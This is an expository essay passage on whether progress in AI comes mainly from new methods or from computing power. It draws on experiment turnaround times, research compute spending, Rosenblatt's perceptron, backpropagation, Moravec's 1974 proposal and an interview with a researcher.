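People find most new methods by trying things on a computer. The Bell Labs network took three days to train in 1989, so one workstation running nonstop could test about 120 ideas in a year. Karpathy's laptop trained the same network in 90 seconds and could test as many in three hours. Dropout dates from 2012, and shifting the pictures must have looked trivial until someone tried it. People with slow machines have to guess which ideas are worth three days of training, and they will often be wrong.

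Ho and colleagues credit method with half of recent progress, but researchers found those methods with the help of thousands of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. The split between method and computing power therefore depends partly on how the results of such experiments are classified.

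Some ideas also have to wait for better hardware. Frank Rosenblatt's neural network of the late 1950s learned by adjusting 512 connections between a 400-pixel camera and eight outputs. Ordinary computers were unsuitable, so it ran on a special machine whose connections were dials turned by motors. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) calls the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues published the standard method for training networks with several layers. In the 1990s it could fairly have been called a minor success at recognizing digits, but AlexNet used essentially the same method in 2012.

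In 1974 Moravec proposed connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers, at a cost of a few billion dollars over ten years. He thought the growing machine would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms". Nobody funded it, and judging by his later calculations, it would probably have been a poor investment. He assumed that the price of computing halves every year, so even a hundredfold increase in computing power would put a researcher only about seven years ahead. He also doubted that ten people with supercomputers could make as many discoveries as a thousand with ordinary machines.

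An unnamed researcher at a large industrial laboratory, interviewed by jefftk (2017) in *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, held the extreme version of the computing-power explanation. The researcher thought that if the hardware and data of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached its 2017 state within ten or twenty years. This is one person's guess and cannot be tested. But even on this account, the founders would have needed a decade or two, not a summer, to work out the methods.
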